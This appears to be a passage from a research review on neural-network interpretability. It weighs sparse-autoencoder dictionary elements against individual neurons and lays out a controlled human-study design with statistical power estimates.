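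Korznikov and colleagues also tested sparse autoencoders on artificial data whose true features they knew. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space as the true features and made each data point from about 20 of them. They trained four types of sparse autoencoder, each with the correct number of elements and the correct sparsity. In the simpler setting, where all features were equally common, three types explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the features. For one of these types, BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a similarity above 0.8 with any element. The fourth type, TopK, found 99.9% of the features.

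In a more realistic setting, some features were active in 6% of data points and others in 3 per million. All four types of dictionary reconstructed about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the other three recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common. A dictionary can therefore reconstruct data well without finding the features, even when the data consist only of those features.

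### What defenders of dictionaries can answer

Nobody appears to have published a point-by-point reply to either control, but there are several answers to the random dictionaries.

A soft-frozen dictionary can learn a great deal about the network, even though its decoder directions must stay close to their random starting points. Suppose an element starts in a random direction r, perpendicular to a true feature f. The direction 0.8r + 0.6f has length 1 and a similarity of exactly 0.8 with r, so the rule permits it, and its similarity with f is 0.6. If the 73,728 starting directions are spread evenly over the 2,304 dimensions, the one nearest to f will typically have a similarity of about 0.09 with it, which raises the reachable maximum to 0.67. This is just below the 0.7 at which Paulo and Belrose counted elements from two training runs as the same. Korznikov and colleagues single out the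 soft-frozen version as the one that matched the trained dictionaries on interpretability.

When the decoder is frozen, the encoder is still trained, and vice versa. People or models describe an element by reading the inputs that activate it, and the encoder can learn to pick out a coherent set of inputs even with a frozen decoder. A good description score for a random direction may therefore reflect real learning in the encoder. A good score with a frozen encoder is harder to explain this way, because random weights fix what each element responds to, apart from the threshold.

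The tests may also be at fault. Chanin audited these benchmarks, though not in reply to the controls, and concluded that the field needs better ones. The audit put the smallest reliable difference for automated interpretability at 0.016, so a gap of 0.03 is probably real, if small. For probing, the smallest reliable difference was 0.035 with one element and 0.012 with five, so a gap of 0.03 could be noise with one element but not with five. These thresholds come from a different dictionary and leave out the variation between training runs, so they are only a rough guide. The most reliable measure Chanin found was a form of probing that uses 113 datasets instead of five, and the random control would be worth repeating with it.

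The 7% to 9% figure on artificial data also overstates the failure for everyday use, because it counts a feature that is active three times in a million as much as one that is active 60,000 times. Given the frequencies that Korznikov and colleagues chose, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature activations, and the most common 43% account for nearly 99%. A dictionary could therefore miss most features and still cover most activations, though a safety researcher might care most about the rare features.

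All of this weakens the claim that sparse autoencoders learn nothing, but the usual scores still aren't evidence that the network uses what they learn. There is also older evidence that dictionaries leave out things the network needs. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that replacing one layer's activations with a dictionary's reconstruction reduced a language model's performance to about that of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. In the discussion that followed, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda thought that nobody knew how to evaluate these dictionaries but guessed that they could still be useful.

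### Subject–verb agreement with 200 neurons

Neurons have no reconstruction error, because they are what the network computes with. The usual objection to them is that any given behaviour involves too many neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* by looking for circuits, small sets of units that carry out a particular task. The model's task was to choose a verb that agrees with its subject. For example, it should prefer "are" to "is" after "The parents", and "does" to "do" after "The athlete that the managers like".

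They measured m, the model's score for the right verb form minus its score for the wrong one, averaged over the test sentences. Two further measures compare the circuit with the whole model. In both, researchers replace each removed unit's activation with its average.

faithfulness = (m with only the circuit − m with no units) / (m of the full model − m with no units)

completeness = (m with everything except the circuit − m with no units) / (m of the full model − m with no units)

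Suppose m is 5 for the full model and 1 with all units removed. If the circuit alone gives 4.6, its faithfulness is 3.6/4 = 0.9. If the rest of the network without the circuit gives 1.4, completeness is 0.4/4 = 0.1. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, so lower completeness is better, despite the name. Completeness is measured to detect backups. If two groups of neurons can each do the whole job, a circuit containing only one of them has a faithfulness of 1, but its completeness is also 1 because the other group can still do the job.

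In Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect scores on both measures, and circuits made of dictionary elements were no smaller. The model has about 459,000 neurons. Arora and colleagues count the same neuron at two positions in a sentence as two units, so the number of different neurons may be lower.

The result depends on where one reads the neurons. Each multilayer perceptron (MLP) in this model has 14,336 neurons, and each neuron applies a nonlinear function separately. A matrix called the down-projection then converts their activations into 4,096 numbers, each a weighted sum of all the activations, which the MLP adds to the residual stream. Earlier circuit studies used these sums as their neuron baseline, although the sums, like the coordinates of the residual stream, have no special status. When Arora and colleagues read the neurons before the down-projection, where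 they form a privileged basis, the circuits became about 100 times smaller.

Even then, neuron circuits chosen with integrated gradients were somewhat larger than dictionary circuits. The gap closed when the researchers chose neurons with RelP, which treats the network's nonlinear steps as linear around the given input and needs one backward pass instead of the ten they used for integrated gradients. RelP only selects the neurons, and the faithfulness and completeness scores come from the original network.

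The comparison with dictionaries was also uneven, because the MLP dictionaries, which came from a public collection, described the outputs of the down-projection, while the winning neurons came before it. A dictionary of those neurons' activations might have produced smaller circuits. On the other hand, circuits built from dictionary elements could include the dictionary's reconstruction error as a unit whenever it was important enough, and nobody can read that unit.

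### Neurons that work in groups

Researchers chose the subject-verb agreement task in advance. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) searched the same Llama model for groups of neurons without choosing tasks first.

For each of ten million prompts, they scored every neuron by the size of its activation times the gradient of the log-probability of the model's most likely next word, and recorded the top five neurons in each layer. They connected pairs of neurons that appeared in these lists together unusually often, then used a clustering algorithm to divide the graph into communities of up to 128 neurons. They tested the communities on new prompts by zero ablation, measuring the effect with KL divergence, which is 0 if the model's next-word predictions stay the same and grows as they change. A community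 counted as explaining a layer's contribution to a prediction if removing the community changed the prediction a lot, removing the layer's other neurons changed it little, and removing nearly the whole layer changed it a lot. They never removed a few neurons that are important on almost every prompt. The same test can cover several layers at once.

One community of six neurons, spread across six layers, makes the model choose a word that starts with a vowel after "an". Removing these neurons gave a median divergence of 4.99, while removing six random neurons had almost no effect. Keeping only these six and four always-active neurons, out of the 86,016 in those layers, gave a divergence of 0.053.

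These six neurons also show that ablating one unit at a time can mislead. With the rest of the six layers already removed, taking out any one of the six neurons left the average divergence between 0.06 and 0.07, about the same as with all six in place. Removing all six raised it to 4.56. A researcher who tested them one by one would have concluded that the model uses none of them. Another community, which copies names from earlier in the text, lacks such backups, and removing a single neuron from it raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

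The communities explained the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3% of new prompts, compared with 3% for a random baseline. They explained the contribution of at least twelve layers on 3.3% of prompts. Common phrases such as "each other" make up the largest class of communities. Shilov and colleagues point out that failing to find a community doesn't prove that none exists. For example, they looked only at the last position in each prompt, so they would have missed any computation that depends on neurons at earlier positions.

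### Few neurons, but can anyone read them?

Supporters of dictionaries can accept all of this and still say that the parts of a small circuit may not be readable. Suppose one neuron responds to plural nouns and to French, and another to plural nouns and to computer code. In a test on short English sentences, both behave as plural detectors. The circuit is small and faithful, and the researcher may call both neurons "plural". But their top examples from ordinary text would mix plural nouns with French or code, and a person who saw only those examples might not guess that either neuron has to do with grammar.

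Arora and colleagues concede part of this point, writing that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. In one case study, they asked a version of Llama for the capital of the state containing Dallas and found 257 important neurons. They picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing a group's activations usually changed the answer as its label suggested, and one "say a capital" neuron could switch the answer from the capital to the state in most of their 50 questions. Doubt remains about the other 234 neurons in the Dallas circuit.

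A compromise is to build dictionary elements out of small groups of neurons. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, factorised MLP activations much as NMF does, but allowed negative weights in the directions and kept only the largest weights in each. Elements for the days of the week shared a core of neurons, and each day added a few of its own. A core neuron, under this account, contributes to the concept "Monday" without standing for it. Amplifying an element while the model generated text steered the text towards the element's concept more successfully than using elements from two public collections of sparse autoencoders. The two kinds of element detected concepts about equally well.

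Other researchers now argue that individual neurons are readable. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay offered as a working hypothesis, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in one model have a single main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. In a companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested both use and readability in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token through only some of its MLP blocks, called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the experts' activations to zero raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. A judge given descriptions written by AI agents could tell with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would be active in a passage. But the comparison passages were random text, which makes the task easy, and the descriptions work best for strong activations.

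The sparsity figure comes from a single model, and the absolute numbers from other models look less reassuring. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Nobody can read that many neurons for every token, although a single behaviour may depend on far fewer.

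Whether a neuron is readable can also depend on whether one looks at its inputs or its effect on the output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama that is active for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and for John, the author of the fourth Gospel. Its inputs make it look like a clear example of a polysemantic neuron, but in both cases it makes the model more likely to write "John". An automated description of the neuron's inputs didn't mention the name. In the sampled cases, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. The forced-choice studies show people only what activates a unit, so they would give such a neuron a low score however clear its effect.

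### Which neurons?

One basis can be easier for people to read while another better describes what the model uses. In image networks, people did better with dictionary elements than with neurons. In Llama, circuits made of neurons were as small as those made of dictionary elements and had no reconstruction error. These results are compatible because the first concerns what people recognise in a unit's inputs, while the second concerns which units are needed for the network to complete a task.

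Studies of neurons may not all concern the same kind of neuron. Arora and colleagues read an MLP at two places and got circuits that differed a hundredfold in size, and researchers have used the word "neuron" for the units at both. They have also used it for coordinates of the residual stream, as in the neuron baseline of the MonoSemanticity study. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects trained transformers to compress features in the residual stream but not in their MLP neurons, partly because superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. If that is right, a dictionary has much more to untangle in the residual stream, and beating residual-stream coordinates is little evidence that it would beat MLP neurons. The sign of the activation can also matter. The "John" neuron adds the name only when its activation is negative, so a list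 of its highest activations would omit every case in which it does so.

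## How to compare the two fairly

No published human study appears to compare neurons with dictionary elements and also rule out the main alternative explanations for any difference between them. Such a study would need few new techniques, because researchers have already used most of the methods separately. Anyone designing it would first have to decide what to compare.

### Three questions that need different samples

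The claim that dictionary elements are easier to understand than neurons can mean at least three things.

1. A random neuron is harder to read than a random element. This matters to a researcher who opens up a layer and starts looking at its units. To test it, one draws neurons at random from the layer and elements at random from one dictionary of the whole layer. Templeton and colleagues drew 100 of each, though from different places in the model.
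2. A given neuron is harder to read than the elements that contribute to it. This matters to someone who has found a confusing neuron and wonders whether to break it up. The sample then consists of random neurons together with the elements behind each one.
3. The whole set of elements explains the layer better than the whole set of neurons. This matters to someone choosing a basis for a full account of a network. It takes random samples from both sets, plus a measure of how much of the layer's effect each set covers.

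A dictionary rebuilds a neuron's activation as a sum in which each element adds its coefficient times its weight on that neuron, so one can find the elements behind a neuron by calculating these contributions. Suppose a lettering element supplies 50% of a neuron's activation, a wheels element 30% and a fence element 20%, and people score 90%, 80% and 60% on them. Their average score, weighted by contribution, is 81%, but a study that tested only the largest contributor would report 90%.

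In their comparison of ResNet50 and VGG16, Colin and colleagues tested one of the ten elements for each neuron, the one that was most often dominant. They rejected a random choice because some elements might capture only noise, and they rejected the most important element because they had not chosen the neurons by importance. Testing every contributing element and weighting the scores by contribution would avoid having to choose one. Elements that capture only noise would usually contribute little, so they would have little effect on the result.

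Comparing whole sets of units can give a different result from comparing randomly chosen units. Suppose people understand 55% of a layer's neurons and 65% of a dictionary's elements, but the dictionary captures only 80% of the layer's effect on the output. A randomly chosen element is then more likely to be understood than a randomly chosen neuron. But if all units in a set matter equally, people can account for 55% of the layer's effect with neurons and 0.65 × 80% = 52% with elements.

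The simplest of these comparisons is between randomly chosen neurons and randomly chosen elements, and no human study of an image model appears to have made it. A good version could compare 50 neurons and 50 elements from each of six ResNet50 layers at different depths. Several layers are necessary because the advantage of elements may depend on depth.

### What has to be equal

The neurons and the dictionary must come from the same place in the network. For ResNet50, this means reading the neurons after the ReLU and training each dictionary on those same activations. Otherwise, a difference in scores could come from where the units were taken rather than from the kind of unit.

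Each dictionary should have as many elements as its layer has neurons, because larger dictionaries tend to contain narrower elements, whose top images look more alike. In *Sparse Transformer* (2026), an automated judge gave the neurons of a transformer trained to keep few neurons active a score of 0.866. Neurons scored 0.605 in an ordinary network with the same prediction error and 0.667 in one with the same width, so the lead is about a quarter smaller when the widths are equal. That study compared networks rather than bases, but a dictionary much wider than its layer raises the same problem. After the equal-width test, the researchers can repeat it with wider dictionaries.

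Neurons and learned directions should both be sampled at random after the same exclusions, but a rule that looks neutral can still favour one side. In their study of six vision transformers, Colin and colleagues dropped SAE elements that were active on more than 10% of image patches, which removed about 7 to 90 candidates per network. Neurons are usually active far more often, so the same rule could remove much of the layer. Excluding only units that never activate is safer.

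Randomly drawn neurons and elements may not matter equally to the network's output. In VGG16, for example, Colin and colleagues found that the elements they tested were slightly more important than their partner neurons (p = 0.001). Picking units to equalise importance would make the samples less representative, so it is better to keep the random samples, measure every unit's importance the same way, and check whether neurons and elements of similar importance still differ in score.

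Researchers should train the dictionary on one set of photographs and rank all units on another. Colin and colleagues ranked each dictionary element on only 2,900 photographs, the 2,500 that activated its partner neuron most and the 400 that activated that neuron least. They had learned the element from 300 of those photographs. It is unclear whether this raised or lowered the scores. The element's best examples may have been missing from the 2,900, but most of those photographs activated the neuron strongly, which may have made the examples more uniform.

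Participants should see more than the inputs that activate each unit most strongly. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* that checking a description against the top images measures only recall, or whether the description covers the images that activate the unit. "Animals" has perfect recall for a golden-retriever detector, although most animals do not activate it. Paulo and Belrose found that accuracy stayed high across the whole activation range for the most readable elements and fell more sharply for the others. A gap between neurons and elements could therefore be larger at moderate activations than at the highest ones.

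The query images could come from three parts of the ranking of 50,000 photographs, for example the top 200, around the 1,000th and around the 5,000th. Many sparse elements will have a coefficient of zero by the 5,000th photograph, so trials that use them at that rank have no right answer. Researchers should leave out those trials and report how many units they tested at each rank.

Participants should see the same screen layout, number of reference images and instructions for both kinds of unit. Showing crops for learned directions and whole photographs for neurons would be unfair, because a crop makes the pattern easier to find. Researchers should also use the same method for both to reduce each unit's grid of activations to one number.

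Finally, the weakly activating images should be as close in subject to the strongly activating ones for elements as they are for neurons. Even the same search procedure may find closer matches for one kind of unit than for the other. The number of WordNet steps needed in each trial measures how far apart the two sets of images are in subject, so the researchers can compare neuron and element trials that needed the same number of steps.

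### Conditions and rival explanations

Even a perfectly matched comparison of neurons and elements leaves open why one of them scored higher. Control conditions can narrow this down.

| Condition | What participants see | Rival explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron | top images of a random neuron | the task is easy for any unit of the network |
| Full-layer dictionary element | top images of a random element | the advantage exists only in small dictionaries fitted to one neuron's top images |
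| Random direction | top images of a random mixture of neurons | any mixture of neurons would do as well |
| Dictionary from an untrained network | top images of an element learned from a network with random weights | the score comes from the photographs and the architecture, not from training |
| Cluster of similar images | photographs that a separate network judges to be alike | people only need the photographs to look alike |
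| Uninformative references | the usual trial, but with mid-ranked images in place of the strongly activating ones | people find the answer by elimination |

A control rules out its explanation only if the real elements score clearly higher than the control does.

Korznikov and colleagues describe two ways to draw random directions. One treats all directions as equally likely, and the other draws them from a normal distribution with the same covariance as the activations, so they tend to point where the activations vary most. The second kind is a harder baseline to beat because the top images for each direction are more likely to share something. Korznikov and colleagues also gave their trained and restricted dictionaries the same starting values, data order and training settings. The dictionaries for the trained and untrained networks should share these too.

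The best way to make the untrained network is to redraw the trained network's weights at random while keeping the mean and variance of each weight matrix. Heap and colleagues found that language models randomised this way resembled the trained model more than the same models did at the start of training. They suspect that the overall size of the weights, which training changes, explains this. Anyone doing this with ResNet50 would also have to recompute the averages that its normalisation layers use.

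A study that uses an untrained network as a control should test neurons as well as directions in that network. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* reports that directions found by clustering scored higher than neurons on an automated measure of interpretability even before training. Suppose directions beat neurons by 85% to 77% in the trained network and by 66% to 61% in the untrained one. Five points of the eight-point advantage would then be present without training, and only three would depend on it.

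The clusters should come from a separate network, because clusters of ResNet50's own activations would be another kind of dictionary. They should also be about as large as the groups of photographs that activate the elements. If people do as well with clusters as with elements, the elements may still be real features of the network, but people's scores are not evidence that they are.

Researchers need to test both neurons and learned directions with uninformative references, since people may be able to eliminate wrong answers more often for one than for the other. With a baseline for each, researchers can compare the shares of trials that people solved by understanding, rather than comparing raw scores.

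With a neuron condition for the untrained network and uninformative references for both bases, the design has eight kinds of trial. A 40-trial session could contain five of each, in random order. Colin and colleagues instead showed each participant only neurons or only elements, which makes it harder to guess what the study compares. But the trials look the same and carry no labels, so mixing them reveals little about the comparison, and it prevents one group from scoring higher just because its members are better at the task. No participant should see both a neuron and an element with overlapping images.

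### The statistical model

The analysis should estimate the difference between neurons and elements while allowing for variation between people and between units. A suitable model is a logistic regression,

log(P / (1 − P)) = β₀ + β₁ × element + participant + unit,

where P is the probability of a correct answer and "element" is 1 for dictionary elements and 0 for neurons. The left side is the log-odds, which can take any value, whereas a probability must stay between 0 and 1. For a typical participant and unit, a rise from 80% to 85% changes the log-odds from 1.39 to 1.73, so β₁ would be about 0.35. The last two terms are random effects. The model gives every participant and every unit their own adjustment, and assumes that the adjustments are drawn from bell curves centred on zero.

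The term for variation between units matters most. Suppose 80 neurons and 80 learned directions each receive 33 answers, and the average score is about 80%. If all 2,640 answers for each type of unit were independent, the standard error of the difference would be 1.1 percentage points. But 33 answers about one confusing neuron mostly repeat the same information. With realistic variation between units, the standard error is more than twice as large.

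In the 2026 version of their paper, Colin and colleagues compared participants' overall scores with a Mann–Whitney test, which checks whether scores in one group tend to rank higher than those in the other. The test accounts for variation between people but not between units. Its result therefore supports a conclusion about how other people would do on the same 80 pairs, but not about how people would do on other neurons and elements.

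Each unit should have several sets of images, and the basic model needs a random effect for the set, since one set may be clearer than another. A claim that the advantage grows with depth, or is larger in one network than in another, also requires an interaction term. For two networks, this term is β₃ × element × network, where β₃ measures how much the advantage differs between them.

The result of an interaction can depend on the scale. Suppose the score rises from 76% to 85% in one network and from 88% to 95% in another. The first rise is larger in percentage points (9 against 7), but the second is larger in log-odds (0.95 against 0.58). Researchers should choose the scale before they see the data. Percentage points are easier to interpret, and researchers can calculate them from the fitted model.

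### More units or more answers per unit?

With a fixed budget, researchers can test many units briefly or a few thoroughly. Before their study of six vision transformers, Colin and colleagues ran a pilot with 80 units from DINOv2. They then drew 200 smaller samples from the pilot data for each design to see how much the average score would vary.

| Design | Standard deviation of the average score |
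|---|---|
| 10 units, all answers | 0.029 |
| 30 units, all answers | 0.014 |
| 60 units, all answers | 0.006 |
| One image per unit, one trial | 0.038 |
| One image per unit, three trials | 0.028 |
| Ten images per unit, one trial each | 0.008 |

With 60 units, the average was typically within about 0.006 of the full score of 0.556. With one image and three trials per unit, it varied by 0.028. Colin and colleagues concluded that they should use their budget for more units.

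The conclusion is sound, but the table supports it less strongly than it appears to. The designs do not all use the same number of answers. The figures also measure how close a sample comes to the average of these 80 units, not of every unit in the network. They are consistent with never drawing the same unit twice, in which case a sample of all 80 would always give the same average. If so, individual units' scores had a standard deviation of roughly 0.1, and the average of a fresh sample of 60 units from the whole network would vary by about 0.012, twice the figure in the table.

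The pilot also shows the value of using several images. Collecting three answers instead of one on the same image reduced the variation from 0.038 to 0.028, while three independent answers would have reduced it to about 0.022. The difference arises because part of the noise comes from the image itself, and asking more people about the same image does not remove it.

A power calculation shows what this means for comparing neurons with elements. Suppose the true difference is 5 points and average accuracy is about 80%. Assume also that units' true scores have a standard deviation s of 0.15. With n units per basis and m answers per unit, the standard error of the difference is approximately

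√( (2/n) × (s² + (0.8 × 0.2 − s²)/m) ).

The term s² is the variation between units, and the fraction is the noise in measuring each unit. The table also gives results for two other values of s, because s = 0.15 is only an assumption.

| Assumed variation between units, s | 80 units, 33 answers each | 300 units, 9 answers each |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.9 points | 1.3 points |
| 0.15 | 2.6 points | 1.6 points |
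| 0.20 | 3.3 points | 1.9 points |

Both designs need about 2,700 answers per basis. If s is 0.15, the design with 80 units has about a 49% chance of detecting a 5-point difference at the usual 5% significance level, while the one with 300 units has an 88% chance. More participants would hardly help the smaller design, because its standard error would be 2.4 points even with unlimited answers.

The value of 0.15 comes from a pilot by Zimmermann and colleagues, in which the first authors and other lab members judged neurons from two networks. The two networks differed by 10 points, and a power calculation based on the pilot gave a sample size of 86 units per network. The researchers used 84 so that the trials divided evenly among participants. That sample size is reasonable for detecting a difference of 10 points but too small for detecting a difference of 5.

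Nobody has published this variation for random elements of a full-layer dictionary, but it can be roughly checked against the mixed-model results for Colin and colleagues' first experiment. The difference of 4.7 points (z = 2.04) implies a standard error of about 2.3 points, which corresponds to an s of about 0.13.

The full design is affordable. It needs 2,700 answers for each of eight kinds of trial, or 21,600 in total, which 540 participants could provide by completing 40 trials each. If 19% fail the quality checks, as in the ResNet50 and VGG16 study, the researchers would have to recruit about 660 people. At that study's rate of $2.75 per person, this would cost about $1,800 before platform fees.

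### Decisions to make in advance

Barez and colleagues describe recent calls for interpretability research to make falsifiable and reproducible claims. Preregistration helps with both because researchers publish their plan before collecting data, so readers can tell which analyses were chosen in advance.

The plan should fix the layers, the dictionary's size, sparsity and random seed, the rule for choosing units, and the statistical model. In Colin and colleagues' first experiment, changing the rule for choosing units removed about half of the advantage. Readers would trust either result more if the researchers had committed to one rule beforehand. The plan should also name one main comparison and treat the rest as secondary.

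The study should also state the smallest difference that would matter. Zimmermann and colleagues set this at 10 points for differences between networks. All three advantages that Colin and colleagues found for elements, from 4.4 to 8.9 points, would be too small by that standard. Five points is a defensible threshold. If people guess whenever they don't understand, a rise from 80% to 85% correct means that they solve 70% of the trials by understanding instead of 60%. A threshold also lets the study show that any difference is too small to matter, which it does if the whole 95% interval lies between −5 and 5 points.

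Researchers should set exclusion rules in advance because these rules can remove a lot of data. Zimmermann and colleagues rejected 43% of their answers. Among other things, they excluded people who spent less than 15 seconds on the instructions or picked the same position on the screen in more than 90% of trials. Almost a fifth of the rejected answers were excluded only because the person had taken part before. Such rules are sensible, but adjusting them after seeing the results could considerably change a small difference between neurons and learned directions. Researchers should therefore also report the result without exclusions. Mixing neurons and learned directions in every session also helps, because excluding a person then removes answers about both.

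Members of the public are suitable participants for the main test because photographs of everyday things require no special knowledge. But most people who would use a dictionary are researchers, who may recognise patterns that others miss, such as edges or textures in early layers. A smaller group of experts could do the same trials, and the statistical model could include an interaction between expertise and basis. Thirty experts doing 20 neuron trials and 20 element trials each would provide 600 answers per basis. If experts and lay people judge the same units, this is enough to detect whether the advantage of one basis over the other differs between the groups by about seven points, but not a much smaller difference. For medical images or computer code, the main participants would have to be experts.

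### A second task about the model itself

In a forced-choice task, each unit's own activations determine the right answers. Units with simple activations can therefore score well even if they help nobody understand the network. A second task should test whether people can use what they have learned.

One option is to have people describe each unit and then test the descriptions on a wide range of images. Oikarinen and colleagues test descriptions by asking crowd workers whether a description fits each image, then correlating the answers with the unit's activations. Labelling a whole dataset for one description would cost about $600 with three workers per image. Workers also make errors, mislabelling about 13% of images in a small test with clear concepts such as "lizard". If 50 of 50,000 images show lizards, a worker with that error rate would label about 44 of them correctly but also see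 lizards in about 6,500 other images.

Oikarinen and colleagues mainly show workers images that activate the unit strongly and that a cheap automated model rates as likely to fit the description. They give these images less weight in the calculation to correct for showing them more often. They also combine the workers' answers using the known error rate and the automated model's estimate. Together, these steps cut the estimated cost of their study from $108,000 to $720.

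However, correlation can favor elements over neurons. Suppose an element is 1 on 0.1% of images and 0 on the rest. A perfect description of those images has a correlation of 1 with the element. If a neuron's activations follow a bell curve, a perfect description of the 0.1% of images that activate it most has a correlation of only 0.11 with the neuron, because it leaves most of the variation in the activations unexplained. That low score is appropriate if the aim is to explain everything the neuron does, but not if the aim is to find out what it responds to most.

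A fairer comparison would use a task in which the network's output determines the right answer for both bases. Suppose ResNet50 classifies a bus with an advertisement on its side as a shop. Participants see the reference images for the three neurons, or the three elements, that contributed most to this mistake. They then predict whether covering the advertisement or covering the wheels would correct it. The researchers find the answer by running both edited photographs through the network. The photographs, edits and right answers are the same for neurons and elements, so only the explanations differ.

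A third group should make the same predictions without seeing any units, because people can often guess what matters in a photograph. In the earlier experiment with partly covered photographs, references improved accuracy by only about seven points. The gain from explanations may again be small, so this task could need more participants than the forced-choice task.

People could also try to correct the network. They would choose one unit to switch off, and the researchers would count how many similar mistakes this fixed in new photographs and how many correct answers it spoiled. Removing an element usually changes the activation vector more than removing a neuron does, so the researchers would need to compare each choice with switching off a random unit from the same basis. Suppose people's choices fix 12% of mistakes with neurons and 20% with elements, while random choices fix 2% and 9%,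 and none of these choices spoils any correct answers. Elements fix more mistakes, but people's understanding adds about the same amount, 10 percentage points with neurons and 11 with elements.
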